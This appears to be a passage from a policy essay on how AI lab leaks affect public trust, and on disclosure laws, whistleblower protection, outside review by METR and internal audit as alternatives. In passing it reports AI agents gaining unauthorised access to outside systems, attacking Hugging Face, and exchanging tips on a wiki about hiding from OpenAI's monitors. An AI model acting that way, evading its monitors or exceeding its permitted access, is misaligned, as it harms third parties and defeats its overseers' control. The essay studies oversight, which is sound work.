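After the Musk trial ended in May 2026, Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* concluded that the trial had "cemented a growing public fear" that money, power and personal rivalries drive the people building AI. The article quotes two critics of the industry, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla. It says that public approval of AI had fallen below approval of the war in Iran and of the US immigration enforcement agency. But it does not compare opinion before and after the trial, so the low approval does not show when or why people turned against AI.

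Earlier surveys suggest that leaks were not the main cause. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% a year later and 50% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults.

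Almost all of that increase came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employees' complaints about Google's Bard also leaked then, but ChatGPT reached far more people. Concern then stayed level through Altman's dismissal, the exit agreements and the open letter from insiders.

A Gallup survey for Bentley University measured trust more directly. In May 2025, 31% of about 3,000 US adults trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Trust rose during two years when OpenAI's internal disputes were often in the news. However, the question covered businesses in general, and people may trust their bank's use of AI more than a frontier lab's.

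Both surveys predate the leak of Meta's rules, the Tumbler Ridge report and the Musk trial, so leaks could have had more effect since. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. By then people had many reasons for concern besides the leaks. Some feared for their jobs, some had had bad experiences with chatbots, and politicians were arguing about AI before the midterm elections. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had attacked another company.

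The same problem arises in Canada. The Logic reported that the news about the attacker's ChatGPT messages brought AI "to the political fore", and that recent polls showed unease about jobs, privacy and the social fabric. But the killing of eight people would have alarmed Canadians even if OpenAI had announced its role itself.

No known study separates the effect of leaks from these other causes. A researcher could measure the effect on trust by randomly assigning people to read a leaked account of a lab's decision, the lab's own account of the same facts, or an unrelated article. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a leak damages trust more than the lab's own account does.

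### The costs of leaks

Leaks can discourage staff from writing down their concerns. The best evidence that a company will change how its employees communicate when it fears exposure comes from Google, though it was worried about lawsuits rather than leaks. In 2008 Google told employees to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects, and it stopped saving most internal chat messages by default. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve chats for a case about its app store.

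It is harder to tell whether leaks have had the same effect at AI labs since 2022. Sutskever's disappearing email and WilmerHale's oral findings do not show that ordinary staff write less. If staff did write less, outsiders would lose some of their best evidence. For example, if Jason Kwon had answered Murati by telephone about the GPT-4 Turbo review, only their memories of the call would remain. A lab's own safety reviewers would also have trouble following up objections that nobody recorded.

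Officials may also repeat leaks that turn out to be wrong. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, for example, cited the disputed Reuters story about the Q* letter. Once a claim appears in a congressional letter, readers may think Congress has checked it.

Another drawback is that the leaks draw attention to personalities. Axios' account of the Musk trial mentions a 2017 email in which OpenAI's leaders worried that Musk "could become a dictator", and texts in which Altman pleaded to attend board meetings after his dismissal. Such messages are memorable, but readers learn little from them about how OpenAI tests a model. A chief executive's character is still relevant when the lab lets that person make the final decision on a release. But people may expect a new leader to fix a problem that comes from the rules.

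Altman has suggested that press coverage also put him in danger. On 10 April 2026, days after *The New Yorker* published its long investigation of him, someone threw a petrol bomb at his home in San Francisco. In a blog post, Altman mentioned a recent "incendiary" article about him. He wrote that someone had warned him the article would make things more dangerous at a time of great anxiety about AI, and that he had underestimated the power of words.

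Prosecutors said the man they charged was carrying writings about the danger of AI causing human extinction. If they are right, he was probably motivated by fear of AI, which he could have developed without reading about Altman's honesty. The article might still have drawn his attention to Altman, but their description of the writings does not show that it did. Less is known about the motive for a second incident two days later, when someone reportedly fired a gun near the house.

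## Could required disclosure replace leaks?

Leaks reach the public by chance, can get the leaker fired, and sometimes mislead the officials who cite them. By late 2026 there were several more orderly ways to find out what happens inside a lab. Some laws required reports or protected employees who went to an authority. A few labs let outside reviewers in, and internal reviewers could report to a lab's board. These measures would probably have revealed some of the episodes that became public through leaks. But most of these measures concern catastrophes, and they mainly inform regulators or directors, not the public.

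### Reports required by law

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists what they must do:

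1. Publish a safety framework.
2. Publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others.
3. Send assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services.
4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office.

The assessments include a quarterly summary of the risk from internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that meets the threshold, and trivial for the largest labs.

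SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about complying with it. When Altman allegedly told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review, the rules on reviews were a private arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft. A large developer that promised such a review in its framework and then skipped it would now be breaking the law.

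This gives companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic was the first lab to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. It does give the company room to adapt, but it also leaves staff with fewer breaches to report.

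New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

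The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, so it must show compliance another way. Under the Code, companies describe how they use each model, including to develop other models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

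Much of this information stays with governments. SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from public records requests. State officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing reports to other agencies. From 2027 California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents without names, so the public may learn, for example, that five incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

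### Protection for staff who report

SB 53 protects two groups of employees differently, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee of a frontier developer with a contract under California law can safely report a violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act, but SB 53 does not protect them if they go to a newspaper.

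Suppose an engineer who works on a chatbot's user interface learns that a new model can help people make a biological weapon, and that the company plans to release it anyway. If the company's framework forbids the release, the engineer can report a violation. If the framework allows it, SB 53 protects a colleague on the safety team who reports the danger, but probably not the engineer. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear exactly who is covered, so even some safety staff might hesitate to report.

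The risk must also be large enough to endanger 50 lives or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, which points out that this threshold leaves out smaller but significant harms. An employee who goes to the authorities needs "reasonable cause" to believe that such a risk exists. The law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer a lower standard, good faith, which SB 53 applies only to anonymous reports inside the company.

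The company must give monthly updates to anyone who makes such an internal report and send quarterly summaries of the reports to its officers and directors, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). OpenAI's directors had no such summary in December 2022, when they learned of the test in India only by chance.

Reports to the state will help only if officials can understand and act on them. Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite research suggesting that companies improve their own reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously.

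The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and under the AI Act's timetable this protection has covered breaches of that act since 2 August 2026. Workers may report inside the company or to an authority. They may go public if the authority does not act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for insiders to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously. The EU also counts conduct that technically obeys a rule but defeats its purpose as a breach. Workers can therefore report some dangers that technically break no law, but only where there is a relevant rule.

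A proposed US law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements with staff, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors anywhere in the country who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Reports of such a danger would be protected even if no law was broken and fewer than 50 lives were at risk. Congress is not known to have passed the bill.

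### Outside review

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is the clearest example of what an outside reviewer can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic gave them the internal version of its August 2026 report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

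METR thus corrected an overly favourable impression without publishing the examples, whereas a leaker might have had to publish them to be believed. But the review was limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the risk report and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to its comments.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

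METR soon used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the evidence behind them.

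Even so, METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

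Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Without METR's request, the company might have continued to believe that its first search was complete.

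Other labs have also allowed some outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no company had redacted information important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

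These reviews are mostly voluntary, which is their main weakness. Amodei compared evaluators inside the labs to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some lab employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

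METR's criticisms show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but not that it would notice every problem or keep its access after a more damaging finding. Bank supervisors don't risk losing access in this way, because a bank cannot send them away. The Illinois audits could fix part of this problem by making review compulsory, but they will not start until 2028.

### Review inside the company

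A board can also commission its own check. Schuett warns that managers may tell part-time directors what the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate, for example by pointing out that the method behind it is flawed.

Internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a lab follows its framework. They could also examine the safety tests, since a lab may fail to test for a dangerous ability or use tests that don't predict how a model behaves in the real world. The people who built the model may also play down a bad result because they want to release it, and an auditor who reports to the board has less reason to do that.

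However, internal audit adds friction and depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Schuett is cautious about whether it would have changed anything in the dispute between Altman and OpenAI's directors. An audit might have given the directors better evidence than a memo of second-hand complaints, but their reasons for mistrusting Altman went well beyond safety procedures. The public probably would not have seen the auditors' findings.

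Two other proposals concern models that a company uses internally. In 2025 Stix and colleagues recommended an oversight board to supervise decisions on internal deployment and a technical team to monitor the models. Before employees began using a highly advanced model, the company would write a system card and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Stix and colleagues borrowed ideas from the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which restrict developers well before they sell anything.

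Charnock and colleagues set out what a company should disclose about these models. They include any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. If a company will answer only a few questions, they suggest asking:

- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
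- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The last question is particularly useful because the answer would include a number that outsiders could compare across reports.

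### Which substitute would have worked?

The table shows each episode as if all four substitutes had existed at the time, with the laws as they stood in late 2026 and a competent internal audit team at the company.

| Episode | Required reports | Protected reporting | Outside review | Internal audit | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 Turbo: Altman's alleged misstatement** | No | Unlikely | Only with access to staff and messages | Likely | Internal audit, for directors only |
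| **GPT-4o: one week of safety tests** | In part | Possible | Likely | Likely | Outside review |
| **Meta's chatbot standards** | No | Only if another law applied | Unlikely | Possible | A leak |
| **Tumbler Ridge account** | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | A leak or a lawsuit |
| **Agent incidents of 2026** | In part | Likely | Likely | Likely | Outside review, or the victims |

GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board, so a report on the model would have looked normal. The problem was what Altman allegedly told a colleague about the lawyers' advice. An internal auditor who asked how executives decide which models need a review could have found the exchange between Murati and Kwon and would have had a duty to tell the directors.

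A published report on GPT-4o would have described the tests and their results, but OpenAI could have left out that staff felt rushed. An outside evaluator would have noticed the deadline. METR, one such evaluator, later complained publicly that it had little time to test another OpenAI model, o3.

Most of these arrangements do not cover Meta's standards or the Tumbler Ridge account because the harm was too small to count as catastrophic, even though eight people died at Tumbler Ridge. METR's reviews of the labs have focused on catastrophic risks, not on conversations with children or reports to the police. The California Legislature's *California Code, Labor Code* preserves older protections for people who report violations of law. These might have helped a Meta employee who believed the standards broke a child protection or consumer law, but OpenAI employees who wanted to call the Canadian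 police had no clear violation to report. Internal auditors might have reviewed a sample of the accounts that OpenAI decided not to refer to the police. At Meta, they would have found approvals from the legal, policy and engineering departments and might have stopped there.

Different laws would suit these two cases better. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would require chatbot companies to submit safety plans, and British Columbia wanted a duty to report credible threats. Such a duty might have made the leak about Tumbler Ridge unnecessary, because OpenAI would have had to decide whether the messages met a legal standard.

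The agent incidents fit the new rules best, but even they may not count as critical safety incidents under California's SB 53. Tech Policy Press criticises the definition in the law's whistleblower provisions as too narrow. That definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes death, injury or loss of property. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. SB 53's reporting rules also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that used a German wiki to exchange tips on hiding from OpenAI's monitors might qualify. The EU's Code is broader and includes cyberattacks, and the European Commission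 did receive a report on the wiki incident.

A disclosure deadline also does little good until the company knows it has a problem. OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect its agents' messages with the Hugging Face attack, and a 15-day limit that began on discovery would not have shortened that delay. Outside reviewers might have shortened it if they had seen the messages and understood them sooner than OpenAI's staff did.

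### Security, trade secrets and box-ticking

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. If a lab reveals that it is moving computing power from customers to its own research, competitors may do the same for fear of falling behind. To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and keep the details confidential. This is more careful than most leaks, but it requires the public to trust whoever reads the full version, particularly when much of the best evidence is missing from the published version, as it was in METR's November assessment.

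Disclosure rules can also produce paperwork without improving safety. Schuett worries that labs will comply with their own frameworks only superficially, because a pause is very costly and staff have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Charnock and colleagues add that a company might avoid examining its own practices closely if it would have to disclose what it found. It might also treat the minimum requirements as sufficient, or cite a competitor's weaker rules to justify its own.

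The most basic objection is that the company writes the report. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify it, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would leave a record. That record deters a company only if someone might later expose the falsehood, and for internal models, usually only an employee or an evaluator with unusual access could do so.

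Company reports can still contain bad news. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training on misaligned behaviour while producing a model. The company's report also mentioned two internal models by code name. Readers learned all this without a leak. But the report made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was until METR saw the withheld examples. Required reports therefore work best alongside outside reviewers and staff who can safely contradict them.

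The disclosure laws could change. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. According to Calvin, as relayed by Mowshowitz, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models, though it also contained good provisions. Amodei replied that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version, but he accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. US lobbying law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they lobby on, but not to publish the drafts they send to Congress.
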